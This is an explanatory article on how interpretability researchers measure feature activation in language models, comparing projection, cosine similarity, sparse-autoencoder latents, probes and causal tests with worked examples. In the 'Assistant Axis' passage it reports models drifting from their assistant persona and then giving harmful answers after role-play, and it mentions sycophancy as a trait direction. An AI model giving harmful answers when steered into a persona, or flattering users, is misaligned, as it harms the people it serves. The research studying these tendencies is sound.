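# How to measure how strongly a feature is active in a neural network's representation

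## What it means for a feature to be active

Neural networks compute with long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's behaviour, that researchers think these numbers represent, such as "this text is about baseball" or "the model is about to refuse". A feature can be strongly active, weakly active or inactive on a given input. A *measure of activation* is any rule that turns the network's internal numbers and a chosen feature into one number for how active the feature is. Researchers use at least five such rules, which can give conflicting results for the same input, partly because they measure different things.

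### Representations and the residual stream

A network processes its input in layers, each of which takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and outputs another. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token position. The vector at one layer for one position is the *representation*, written x. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

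*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this vector changes through the model. The model first looks up a starting vector for the token, called its embedding. Each layer then reads the current vector through a linear map, which takes weighted sums of the entries, and adds its result back to the vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the *residual stream*, and information stays in it unless a later layer removes it.

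Layers read the residual stream by taking weighted sums of its entries, so a later layer can easily pick up any quantity that some weighted sum recovers. The individual entries have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

### From neurons to features

Activation used to be easy to define. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is the one number it outputs, which anyone running the network can read. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about the image classifier GoogLeNet, relied on this definition. Its method starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to increase a chosen neuron's activation.

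It was hard to tell what a neuron's activation measured. One GoogLeNet neuron responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, so a high activation did not show which of them was in the image. The same article reported that random combinations of neurons often looked interpretable too, though less often than single neurons did. So there is reason to treat single neurons as features, but combinations of neurons are also candidates.

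Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with one clean meaning seemed rare in large language models. The residual stream raises a more basic problem because it has no special axes, and so no neurons to read. Researchers therefore turned to measuring features, and they have to define a feature before they can measure how active it is.

It is hard to define a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network has discovered and its users have not. The third, which the paper mostly uses, counts properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though the paper acknowledges that this is slightly circular. *How Many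 Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a broad definition like the first, in which a feature is a function that assigns a number to every text, whether or not any model computes it. This definition is useful for measurement because it fixes a feature's value independently of the network, so a measurement of that feature in the network can be right or wrong.

### Why researchers treat features as directions

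The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that networks represent features as directions in the space of representations. Each feature has a *feature direction* d, a vector of length one, and the more of the feature there is, the further the representation x extends along d. An early clue came from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Another reason to expect this is that networks compute mostly with weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can select a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. Other encodings would generally take more layers to decode.

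Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect reports of linear directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. They also describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover the state of the board from the model's representations. Probes for black versus white stones were 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99% in the fourth of the model's seven layers. The model represented the board linearly, but relative to the player whose turn it was, so a feature can fail to look like a direction because the researcher described it in the wrong terms.

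Researchers don't yet know how much of a network works this way. The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, has known counterexamples. The weak version, that some are, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers state the claim for one feature at a time, in one model, at one place in that model and on one dataset. The same specificity suits measures of activation, because a measurement of the baseball feature at layer 12 of one model may not hold at layer 20, let alone in another model.

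### The additive model

If features are directions, a representation is a sum of them:

x = b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + f₃·d₃ + …

Here b is a constant offset, each d is a feature direction, and each f is a coefficient, zero or positive, for how much of that feature the sum contains. For a sentence about a baseball game in Chicago, the baseball coefficient might be 6, the Chicago coefficient 2, and nearly all the others zero. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) gives this as the form that work on sparse autoencoders commonly assumes. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns to rebuild representations from a few active elements of a large dictionary. Each learned element is called a *latent*, and it may or may not match a feature.

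Most people use "activation strength" to mean the coefficients f, which can't be observed directly. Running the network gives only x. The feature directions have to be estimated, and even knowing them perfectly can leave the coefficients undetermined. For example, suppose b is zero, x has two entries, and there are three feature directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The representation (3, 4) is then 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. Most methods are designed to find the solution with fewer active features, which relies on an assumption about how networks store information that can't be confirmed from x alone.

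Researchers also expect networks to have more feature directions than dimensions in practice. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In *superposition*, a network uses this extra room to represent more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles. This causes *interference*, where one active feature makes others with overlapping directions look slightly active too. The benefit of representing more features can outweigh the interference when each feature is rarely active, because few of them are then active at once. In one toy model from Elhage, Hume and colleagues, a network had to fit five features into two dimensions. It represented only the two most important features when the features were often active, but all five,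 spread out like the corners of a pentagon, when they were inactive 90% of the time.

Interference also means that the best vector for reading a feature can differ from the direction along which the network writes it. Garg and colleagues give the example of overlapping "cat" and "happy" directions. A reading vector for "cat" that is perpendicular to the "happy" direction recovers the cat coefficient exactly, although it does not point along the "cat" direction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that the two vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of equal length. If someone stretches or skews the coordinates of the space, the two vectors must change in different ways to keep their meaning.

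The additive model is an idealization, and there is some evidence against it. If it held, adding "yellow" to a prompt about a shovel should add something to the representation and leave the shovel part unchanged, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik and colleagues ran such prompts through SAEs and found that compatible adjectives switched off latents that the noun alone had switched on. This may be a fault in the SAEs rather than the additive model, since wide SAEs passed the same kind of test on synthetic data built to be additive. Either way, the f that a tool reports is not the same quantity as the f in the equation.

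### Three questions in one

"How active is the baseball feature?" can mean three things. It can be a question about whether the text is about baseball, which a person could answer by reading the text without examining the network. It can be a question about the representation, in which case the answer is the size of f, or how much of the feature the network has written into x. Or it can be a question about the computation that follows, and how much the model uses the feature to produce its output.

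Whether the input has a feature, whether x represents it, and whether later layers use it are separate questions, though their answers often agree. A scouting report that never mentions the sport may still be about baseball, yet an early layer may contain little information about this because the network has not computed it yet. A report on a cricket match might produce a strong baseball signal by mistake. And x can clearly represent a feature that no later layer uses much.

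That last kind of gap is the best documented. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a puzzle-solving network on Sudoku, mazes and the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Linear probes recovered many task variables from the network's representations, but removing the directions they found either had little effect on performance or hurt it about as much as removing random directions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a concept's parent category could be read from four language models, and whether the directions involved influenced the models' word predictions. Two Llama models scored relatively well on both tests. In Qwen3 14B, the category could often be read with reasonable accuracy, but the directions had little causal influence. Models can therefore rely on readable features, but readability alone does not show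 which ones they rely on.

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem earlier. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized the object.

The word "represents" doesn't distinguish information that is present from information the model uses. As *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) notes, it covers everything from a correlated signal that someone can extract to a signal that steers the model when edited. The paper concerns models that control robots, and its running example is the height of a red mug. If a probe can predict the height from x, then x contains information about the height. To test whether the model uses that information, one edits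 x so that the probe predicts a greater height and checks whether the robot acts as if the mug were higher.

Each of the five measures is closest to one of these questions.

| Measure | What it computes | Question it answers most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-product projection | How far x extends along the feature direction d | How much of the feature is in the representation? |
| Cosine similarity | How closely x points along d, whatever the length of x | How much of the feature is there, relative to everything else in x? |
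| SAE activation | The value of one latent in a learned dictionary | How much of the feature is there, once other latents have explained their share? |
| Probe output | The score of a classifier trained on labelled examples | Is the feature present? |
| Causal effect | The change in the output after someone removes, adds or replaces the feature's contribution | How much does the model use the feature? |

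Any of these measures can be evidence about a related question, given an extra assumption. For instance, a high projection suggests that a text is about baseball, provided someone has checked the projection on texts about other things. Better tools will not remove the need for every such assumption, because direction, activation and effect are separate properties. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that two latents can have the same direction and never be active on the same input. Two latents at right angles can also push the model's output the same way.

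### Features that are not single directions

All five measures usually assume that a feature has one direction, and for some features this looks wrong. The best-known exception comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which found that several language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and do the same with the months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Moving the early-layer representation to another day's place on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire vector. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems, so it apparently can't calculate with them.

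It is doubtful that the circle is a continuous scale. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found seven separate weekday clusters in Llama 3.1 8B and little evidence that positions between them are meaningful. When a prompt was split between two days, the representation moved inward along one day's spoke rather than around the circle towards the other day. At an even split, it sat 21–27% closer to the centre. Distance along a spoke therefore behaves somewhat like an activation strength for that day. Weekdays are discrete, though, and a continuous quantity such as colour might give a different result.

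Lee and colleagues list other shapes, including spirals for numbers and concentric layers for a token's position in a sequence. It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues searched systematically and found few that they could interpret, but they could not say whether others were absent or just hard to recognize. Measuring such a feature along a single direction gives misleading results. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the projection onto Monday's direction, measured from the circle's centre, is 62% as large for Sunday and Tuesday as for Monday. This projection does not distinguish Sunday from Tuesday, and it makes Monday look more than half active in a text that mentions only Sunday.

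## Projecting the representation onto a feature direction

When a feature has a single direction, the simplest way to measure its activation is to project the representation onto that direction. The *projection* is the dot product of the representation x with a unit vector d in that direction, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If x = (3, 4) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The result depends on how the researcher found the direction, scaled it, chose a zero point and combined the tokens of a text.

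### Finding a direction

The usual way to find a feature's direction is the *difference in means*. The researcher averages the representations of texts with the feature, does the same for texts without it, and subtracts the second average from the first. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) used a version of this to find directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. The researchers averaged the representations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions.

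Directions for character traits often come from a model's own answers. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to show a trait such as sycophancy, and then the opposite. A second model scored the answers, and the researchers kept only coherent answers that expressed the intended trait. Without this filter, the average would include answers in which the model ignored the prompt.

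In the additive model, the offset b is in both averages, so it cancels. The difference in means is therefore a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how much more active that feature is, on average, in the first group. It points along the baseball direction only if the two groups match in everything except baseball. Baseball articles differ from random web pages in other ways, such as being about sport and often about the United States, so the direction will include some of both. Comparing them with articles about other sports removes most of the "sport" part, but the projection then measures baseball as opposed to other sports.

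The comparison group also determines what a low value means. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) contrasts the opposite poles of a personality trait, whereas earlier work contrasted the trait with a neutral state. A low projection onto a direction from rude to polite suggests rudeness, not just a lack of politeness.

Some researchers clean the direction afterwards. Sofroniew and colleagues found that properties unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced their projections, so they computed the *principal components* of the representations of emotionally neutral transcripts, the directions along which those representations vary most. They then removed each emotion vector's projection onto the top components, using enough components to cover half the variance in the neutral text. Cleaning can also remove useful information. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do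 Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, did something similar for eight emotions in two small Qwen models. The cleaned directions were better at identifying emotions, but not consistently better at predicting whether a text was positive or negative.

A principal component can also serve as the feature direction itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play hundreds of characters and averaged the representations for each character. The first principal component of these averages ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as consultants and reviewers, which resemble the models' usual assistant persona. They also computed the difference in means between the default assistant and the characters. At the middle layer of each model, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.71, where 1 would mean they were identical. That is good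 agreement for two independent methods, but at 0.71, a vector lying entirely along one direction has a projection onto the other of only 71% of its length. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference in means because the first principal component might capture something else in another model.

A third source of directions is the model's weights, which require no examples. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final representation, after rescaling, with a weight vector for that token. The vector for "baseball" can therefore act as a direction for "the model is about to write 'baseball'". This feature is narrower than "the text is about baseball", and the direction may not work in early layers. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the emotion study on Google's Gemma 2 27B and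 found that the emotion vectors matched sensible words in the model's vocabulary only from about layers 22–26 of 46.

### Turning the direction into a score

The next step is to divide the vector by its length. Otherwise, a direction from two widely separated groups would give larger scores than one from two similar groups, only because the difference between their averages is longer. The score is then in the same units as x and still grows with the length of x.

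The researcher then has to choose a zero point. A raw projection is zero when x is perpendicular to d, which doesn't necessarily mean the feature is absent. Suppose articles about baseball have an average projection of 20, other articles average 14, and a new article scores 17. The new article's raw score is 85% of the baseball average, so it looks strongly about baseball. Its score is only 3 if the zero point is the average for other articles, compared with 6 for a typical baseball article, so the feature looks half active. Its score is 0 if the zero point is the midpoint between the two averages.

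Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses the midpoint and also rescales, so that the group with the behaviour averages 1 and the group without it averages −1:

score = 2 × (x − m)·v / ‖v‖²

Here v is the difference in means before scaling, ‖v‖ is its length, and m is the midpoint. The choice of zero affects any claim that a feature is "off", or "twice as active" in one text as in another, but not which of two texts scores higher or by how much. For those claims, the average over texts without the feature is usually the most sensible zero. The choice also matters when editing models. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) found that steering methods that treat the constant as zero can make a model produce nonsense in cases where a method that includes the constant works.

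Finally, a text has one representation per token, but most questions are about the whole text, so the token scores have to be combined. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tested four ways to do this: the mean, the maximum, the last token, and a weighted average. The choice can change the result a lot. If ten tokens in a 200-token article have a baseball score of 8 and the rest have 0, the mean is 0.4 and the maximum is 8. The mean suits properties of the whole text, such as its tone, but dilutes a brief mention. The maximum detects a brief mention, but it tends to rise with length, because every extra token is another chance for an accidental high score.

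The maximum is also a poor guide to where in a passage a feature is active. Hollowell projected about 25 million tokens of ordinary text onto the 171 emotion vectors and looked at the highest-scoring token for each. For 52.6% of the vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word such as "the". Often it was the digit in a placeholder like "NAME_1", which had replaced a person's name. Of the vectors' top documents, 148 contained the emotion word, but the highest score fell on that word in only nine. The passages around the highest-scoring tokens mostly fit the emotion, though. A high maximum is therefore reasonable evidence that a passage involves an emotion, but weak evidence about which word carries it.

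### Interference from other features

Even with a perfect feature direction, the projection can differ from the coefficient f that it is meant to measure. In the additive model, x = b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + f₃·d₃ + …, and taking the dot product of both sides with d₁ gives

d₁·x = f₁ + f₂(d₁·d₂) + f₃(d₁·d₃) + … + d₁·b

The first term is f₁ because d₁ has length one, so d₁·d₁ = 1. Each other feature adds its coefficient multiplied by its overlap with d₁. These terms are the interference. The last term is a fixed offset.

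The projection equals the feature's coefficient when the offset has been subtracted and every other active feature is at right angles to d₁. It can also do so by chance, if the interference terms cancel. Otherwise, the projection can be nonzero for an inactive feature. Suppose the feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the third feature is active, with a coefficient of 5. Then x = (3, 4), and its projection onto the first direction is 3, although the first feature's coefficient is zero. Interference can also make the projection zero for an active feature. If a feature has a coefficient of 3, and another with a coefficient of 5 has an overlap of −0.6 with it, the projection is 3 − 5 × 0.6 = 0.

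How serious this is depends on how much the feature directions overlap. Representations in Gemma 2 27B have 4,608 entries, and two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.015. If 100 other features are active with a coefficient of 1 each, their random positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel and add up to about 0.15. That error is tolerable when the feature being measured also has a coefficient of 1. But related features do not have random directions. Hollowell found that the vectors for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 highest-scoring passages, so a high projection onto one is weak evidence of which emotion is present.

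Subtracting the average over texts without the feature removes some of the interference. If mⱼ is the average coefficient of feature j in those texts, the score becomes

f₁ + (f₂ − m₂)(d₁·d₂) + (f₃ − m₃)(d₁·d₃) + …

This removes the offset b and the interference that a typical text would produce. The remaining score comes from what is unusual about this text. An article on cricket would still get a misleading baseball score, because cricket is far more active in it than in the average comparison text.

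It therefore helps to compare a score with the spread of scores on ordinary text. Hollowell measured how far each emotion's stories scored above ordinary text, in standard deviations. The median was 2.08 and the lowest was 1.01, with vague kinds of distress such as "hurt" and "upset" near the bottom. If scores on ordinary text followed a bell curve, about 2% of that text would score above the average story for the median emotion, and about 16% would for the lowest-scoring emotion. The gaps would probably be smaller on new stories, since the vectors came from these ones.

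### Why the best reading direction can differ from the feature direction

Researchers can avoid much of this interference by using a separate reading vector, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy". *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) makes the same distinction for brain recordings. It separates *patterns*, which describe how a signal appears in the data, from *filters*, which extract the signal. In neural network terms, a pattern is a feature direction and a filter is a reading vector.

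Their simplest example has two sensors. One records a brain signal s plus noise n, such as a heartbeat, and the other records only the noise:

x = (s + n, n)

The signal appears only in the first entry, so its feature direction is (1, 0). Projecting onto that direction gives s + n, which could be almost entirely heartbeat noise. Taking the dot product with (1, −1) instead gives exactly (s + n) − n = s, because (1, −1) is at right angles to the noise direction, (1, 1). The second entry contains no signal, but it gets a weight of the same size as the first because it measures the noise to subtract.

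This reading vector has length √2, so scaling it to length one would give s/√2 instead of s. A reading direction w should therefore be scaled so that w·d = 1, which makes one unit of the feature produce a reading of 1.

In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the averages of two groups differ only in the first entry, so the difference in means is again along (1, 0). Projecting onto it gives a correlation of 0.83 with the true group. The best linear classifier projects onto a vector proportional to (1, 2), which raises the correlation to 0.92. It gives the second entry twice the weight of the first, although the second entry alone has almost no correlation with the group (0.04).

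Haufe and colleagues also derived how to convert between the two kinds of vector. For a single feature, the feature direction d is proportional to Σw, where w is the reading direction and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of entries in x varies together. Conversely, w is proportional to Σ⁻¹d. If s and n are independent and each has a variance of 1, the covariance matrix for the two sensors has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by the reading direction (1, −1) gives the feature direction (1, 0). The two directions coincide when the entries of x are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rare in real data.

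The same correction exists for language models. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe two versions of a simple classifier, one that projects x onto the difference in means and one that first applies the inverse covariance matrix. Braun notes that two groups can overlap heavily along the difference in means and still be easy to separate along another direction. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) applies the distinction to sparse autoencoders, which use encoder vectors to read features and decoder vectors to write them.

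The correction has limitations. A representation with 4,608 entries has a covariance matrix with over 10 million distinct values, which a few hundred examples cannot estimate well. The best reading direction also depends on the texts, because it cancels the noise common in them, so it may do worse on texts with different noise. When features are in superposition, an exact reading direction may not exist. In the earlier example with three directions, a vector that reads the first one exactly would have to be at right angles to both (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), but in two dimensions only the zero vector is at right angles to both.

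The plain difference in means is still useful for editing. The research group EleutherAI showed that neutralizing this direction is necessary and sufficient to erase all linearly readable information about a yes-or-no concept. So a researcher may want to edit a feature with this vector and measure it with another.

### Projections in recent work

Despite these problems, projections have tracked some fairly abstract properties of language models. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed only a number in a prompt, such as the dose of a painkiller that a user reports taking, their emotion scores changed with it. They also ranked 64 activities by asking the model to choose between pairs of them. The model's preference for an activity had a correlation of 0.71 with the projection onto "blissful" and −0.74 with the projection onto "hostile". Across 35 emotions, those with stronger correlations also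 shifted the model's preferences more when the researchers added their vectors to its representations (r = 0.85). Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, reproduced the response to numbers and the correlation with preferences in Llama 3.1 8B.

These results are good evidence that the projections measure something the model uses, but weaker evidence that the "blissful" direction measures bliss in particular. The emotion vectors differ mainly in pleasantness, at least in Gemma, so the directions for many other pleasant emotions might predict preferences about as well.

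Khan and colleagues tested projections on tweets with known sentiment. They projected the models' representations of the tweets onto eight emotion directions found in a separate dataset, then trained a simple classifier on the eight scores. It identified positive and negative tweets with 88.66% accuracy in the smaller Qwen model and 90.70% in the larger one. The eight scores therefore kept most of the information about sentiment, though classifiers given the whole representation did better. The models' own predictions seemed to depend only modestly on these directions. Removing them reduced the models' accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random directions with a matched effect on the representation.

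Lu and colleagues used projections to follow models through conversations, averaging over the tokens in each turn. The models stayed close to their assistant persona when helping with code, and drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. To test whether this drift was linked to harmful answers, the researchers had models play a role for one turn and then made a harmful request. The absolute correlation between the projection in the first turn and the rate of harmful answers in the second was 0.39–0.52, which means the projection explained roughly 15–27% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation depended on the role, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant persona but the demon gave more harmful answers. A single projection measures distance from the assistant persona, so it can't distinguish between personas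 at the same distance.

### The case for projection

Projection takes little compute. Once the direction is known, each measurement in Gemma 2 27B takes 4,608 multiplications and a sum, so a researcher can apply it to every token of a large dataset. Projection is also linear. Adding 2 units of a feature raises its score by exactly 2, whatever else is in the representation, and a researcher can get the average score of a text's tokens by averaging their representations and projecting once.

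Linearity also lets researchers trace a score back to its sources. The residual stream is a running sum, so the projection is a sum as well:

d·x = d·(embedding) + d·(output of layer 1) + d·(output of layer 2) + …

A baseball projection of 6 at layer 12 might consist of 1 from the embedding, 4 from layer 5, 3 from layer 9 and −2 from layer 10. A researcher who wants to know how the model recognized the topic can start with layer 5 and split its contribution further among the parts of that layer. These contributions add up exactly to the projection, but they don't give an exact split of the coefficient f, because each one includes interference. For example, layer 5 might have contributed its 4 by writing a large amount of "cricket".

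## Cosine similarity and whether length should count

A projection depends on two properties of a representation, its length and the direction in which it points. For a feature direction d of length one,

d·x = ‖x‖ × cos(x, d)

where ‖x‖ is the length, or *norm*, of x, and cos(x, d) is the *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if x points along d, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. To compute it, one divides the projection by the norm of x. Doubling every entry of x doubles the projection and leaves the cosine unchanged.

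Dividing by the norm makes the score depend on how large the feature is relative to the rest of x. Suppose the baseball feature has a coefficient of 6, one other feature has a coefficient of 8, and the two directions are perpendicular. The norm is √(36 + 64) = 10, so the baseball cosine is 0.6. If x also contains a third feature, perpendicular to both, with a coefficient of 24, the norm rises to 26 and the baseball cosine falls to 0.23, even though the baseball coefficient and the projection are both still 6.

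### What the next layer reads

Most language models rescale a representation before they use it, which is a reason to prefer the relative score. Each transformer layer contains *sublayers*: one moves information between token positions and another processes each position separately. In most modern models, a step called *RMSNorm* comes before each sublayer:

RMSNorm(x) = √n · (x / ‖x‖) ⊙ g

Here n is the number of entries in x, g is a learned list of multipliers, one per entry, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Because the formula divides by ‖x‖, x and 10x give the same result. Some models, such as Pythia, instead use *LayerNorm*, which subtracts the average of x's entries from each entry and then divides by their standard deviation. Here too, x and 10x give the same result.

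A neuron in the next sublayer takes the dot product of this rescaled vector with its own weight vector r. Moving the multipliers g from x to r gives

r·RMSNorm(x) = √n · ‖g ⊙ r‖ · cos(x, g ⊙ r)

The factors multiplying the cosine are the same for every text, so the neuron's input depends on x only through an angle. A neuron whose input weights point along the baseball direction would therefore receive a signal less than half as strong once the third feature was present. In this sense the cosine is closer than the projection to what the next sublayer receives, though the projection is closer to what earlier layers added to the representation.

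Length still has an indirect effect, because later layers have a harder time changing the direction of a long vector. Sublayers read the rescaled vector but add their output to the original one, and the same output turns a short vector further than a long one. For example, adding a perpendicular output of length 10 turns a vector of length 20 by 27 degrees, but a vector of length 100 by only 6 degrees.

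Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, compared how much direction and length affect the output of Qwen3-8B, an open model. For 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts, they gave one token's representation either its partner's direction, keeping its own length, or its partner's length, keeping its own direction. They measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Replacing the direction changed the predictions 219 times as much as replacing the length. Across three layers, the ratio ranged from 87 to 2,560 and grew with depth, which makes sense if length affects the output mainly through the layers after the replacement.

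Those ratios probably overstate how much more direction matters than length, because a new direction replaces everything the token represented, while two random tokens may happen to have similar lengths. Naihin and Stambler also ran a milder test, comparing a random new direction with multiplying the length by factors from 0.5 to 5. Changing the direction had only 2.2 times the effect of changing the length at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27. Direction matters more in both tests, but length is not negligible, particularly in early layers.

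### Letting training decide how much length counts

Naihin and Stambler then trained sparse autoencoders that could choose how much weight to give length. An SAE scores every latent on each representation and keeps only the highest scores, and the usual score is a dot product with the latent's encoder vector w, plus a constant. They replaced the dot product with

score = e^b · ‖x‖^a · cos(x, w)

after subtracting a learned centre from x and scaling w to length one. Training sets both a and b. The number b only fixes the overall scale, while a controls how much length counts. If a is 1, the score is a dot product, and if a is 0, it is a cosine.

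The choice can reverse which of two representations looks more strongly active. Suppose one has a norm of 100 and a cosine of 0.1 with w, and another has a norm of 20 and a cosine of 0.4. Leaving out the common factor e^b, their scores are:

| Exponent a | Norm 100, cosine 0.1 | Norm 20, cosine 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dot product) | 10 | 8 |
| 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 0 (cosine) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The dot product ranks the long, poorly aligned representation higher. With any exponent below about 0.86, the short one wins.

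The main experiment used 500 million tokens, layer 18 of Qwen3-8B and SAEs with 65,536 latents. The exponent started at 0 and settled near 0.26. In a version where each latent had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none went above 0.5. These SAEs rebuilt the representations as well as a standard one did, each accounting for about 77% of the variance.

Their latents were much better at matching human concepts, though. The researchers used eight labelled datasets on subjects such as languages, programming languages, occupations and news topics. For each concept, they picked the single latent that best predicted the label and measured its accuracy. The average over three training runs was 66.7% for the standard SAE, 80.8% with a shared exponent and 81.3% with separate exponents. In one run, accuracy with separate exponents improved most on languages, from 64.4% to 99.2%, but the average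 gain was still 9.1 percentage points without the language and programming datasets.

Most of the difference came from latents that the standard SAE had not learned. Naihin and Stambler paired latents from the standard SAE with latents from the separate-exponent SAE that had similar directions and were active on the same tokens. This left 55,789 standard latents unpaired. The quarter of tokens with the longest representations accounted for 86% of these latents' activations, compared with the 25% expected if length had no effect. When they used only the 8,661 paired latents from each SAE, the accuracy gap shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0.

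The unpaired latents may not be useless, since they may track something that correlates with length but isn't covered by the eight datasets. When an AI judge tried to describe latents and predict where they would be active, it succeeded for about a fifth of them in each SAE. Both SAEs also had clean latents for obvious concepts such as Python code and French text. The new score seems to help more with the long tail of concepts than with the easiest ones.

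For someone who already has a set of directions and only wants to measure activation, the most relevant experiment is one that changed the score after training. Using SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, Naihin and Stambler kept the weights fixed and swapped the formulas:

| SAE trained with | Accuracy with dot-product score | Accuracy with learned-exponent score |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 69.4% | 76.3% |
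| Learned exponent | 69.8% | 76.6% |

Accuracy depended almost entirely on the formula used to read the features. Swapping the formulas made both SAEs worse at reconstructing representations, lowering explained variance from about 71% to about 60%, because each decoder was trained with the other kind of score. A researcher can therefore use the swap to read features more accurately from an existing dictionary, but not to get a better autoencoder.

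### Evidence that length carries information

The main SAE never learned an exponent of exactly 0 in training. When an SAE was forced to use a plain cosine score in a short run at layer 27, it explained only 0.9% of the variance, and 97% of its latents stopped activating. This failure is weak evidence against the cosine as a measure of a feature, because a cosine can't exceed 1 and the SAE had to rebuild vectors with norms of around 400. Another version scored latents by cosine and restored the correct length after decoding. It explained 76.7% of the variance at layer 18, and its single-latent accuracy was 78.3%, well above the standard SAE's.

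The exponent of 0.26 isn't universal either. Some of it may reflect the need to rebuild long vectors, a need that someone measuring a feature doesn't have. The exponent also varies with depth and training. The shared exponent was only 0.025 at layer 9. At layer 27, the average of the separate exponents rose from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million, so more training might have raised it further. Every exponent started at 0, which may also have influenced the result.

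Sentiment was the only dataset where the standard SAE beat the version with separate exponents, by 91.5% to 88.0%. The version with a shared exponent did slightly better than both, at 92.4%, while the version that scored latents by cosine alone reached only 79.5%. These figures come from a single training run, but they suggest that length carries some information about sentiment, perhaps because strong sentiment makes representations longer.

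A more serious problem is that the cosine score lost its advantage in the deep layers of three LayerNorm models, Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B. Naihin and Stambler also compared the two measures without retraining anything. They removed one latent's direction from a representation, measured the effect on the model's output, and checked whether the cosine or the dot product had predicted that effect better. In Pythia-2.8B, the cosine was the better predictor for almost every latent at layer 8 but for only 40% at layer 24. In Qwen3-8B, that share rose from about 44% at layer 9 to 78% at layer 27.

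This test somewhat favours the dot product, because removing a direction changes x by exactly the projection. But when the researchers compared only tokens whose representations had similar lengths, the cosine did better for just 40–70% of latents in Qwen, so much of its advantage comes from comparing short representations with long ones. The LayerNorm result has no good explanation yet. Naihin and Stambler suggest that the average of a representation's entries carries information about its length into the sublayer, but they didn't test this, and LayerNorm cancels overall length just as RMSNorm does.

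### Centring and dominant dimensions

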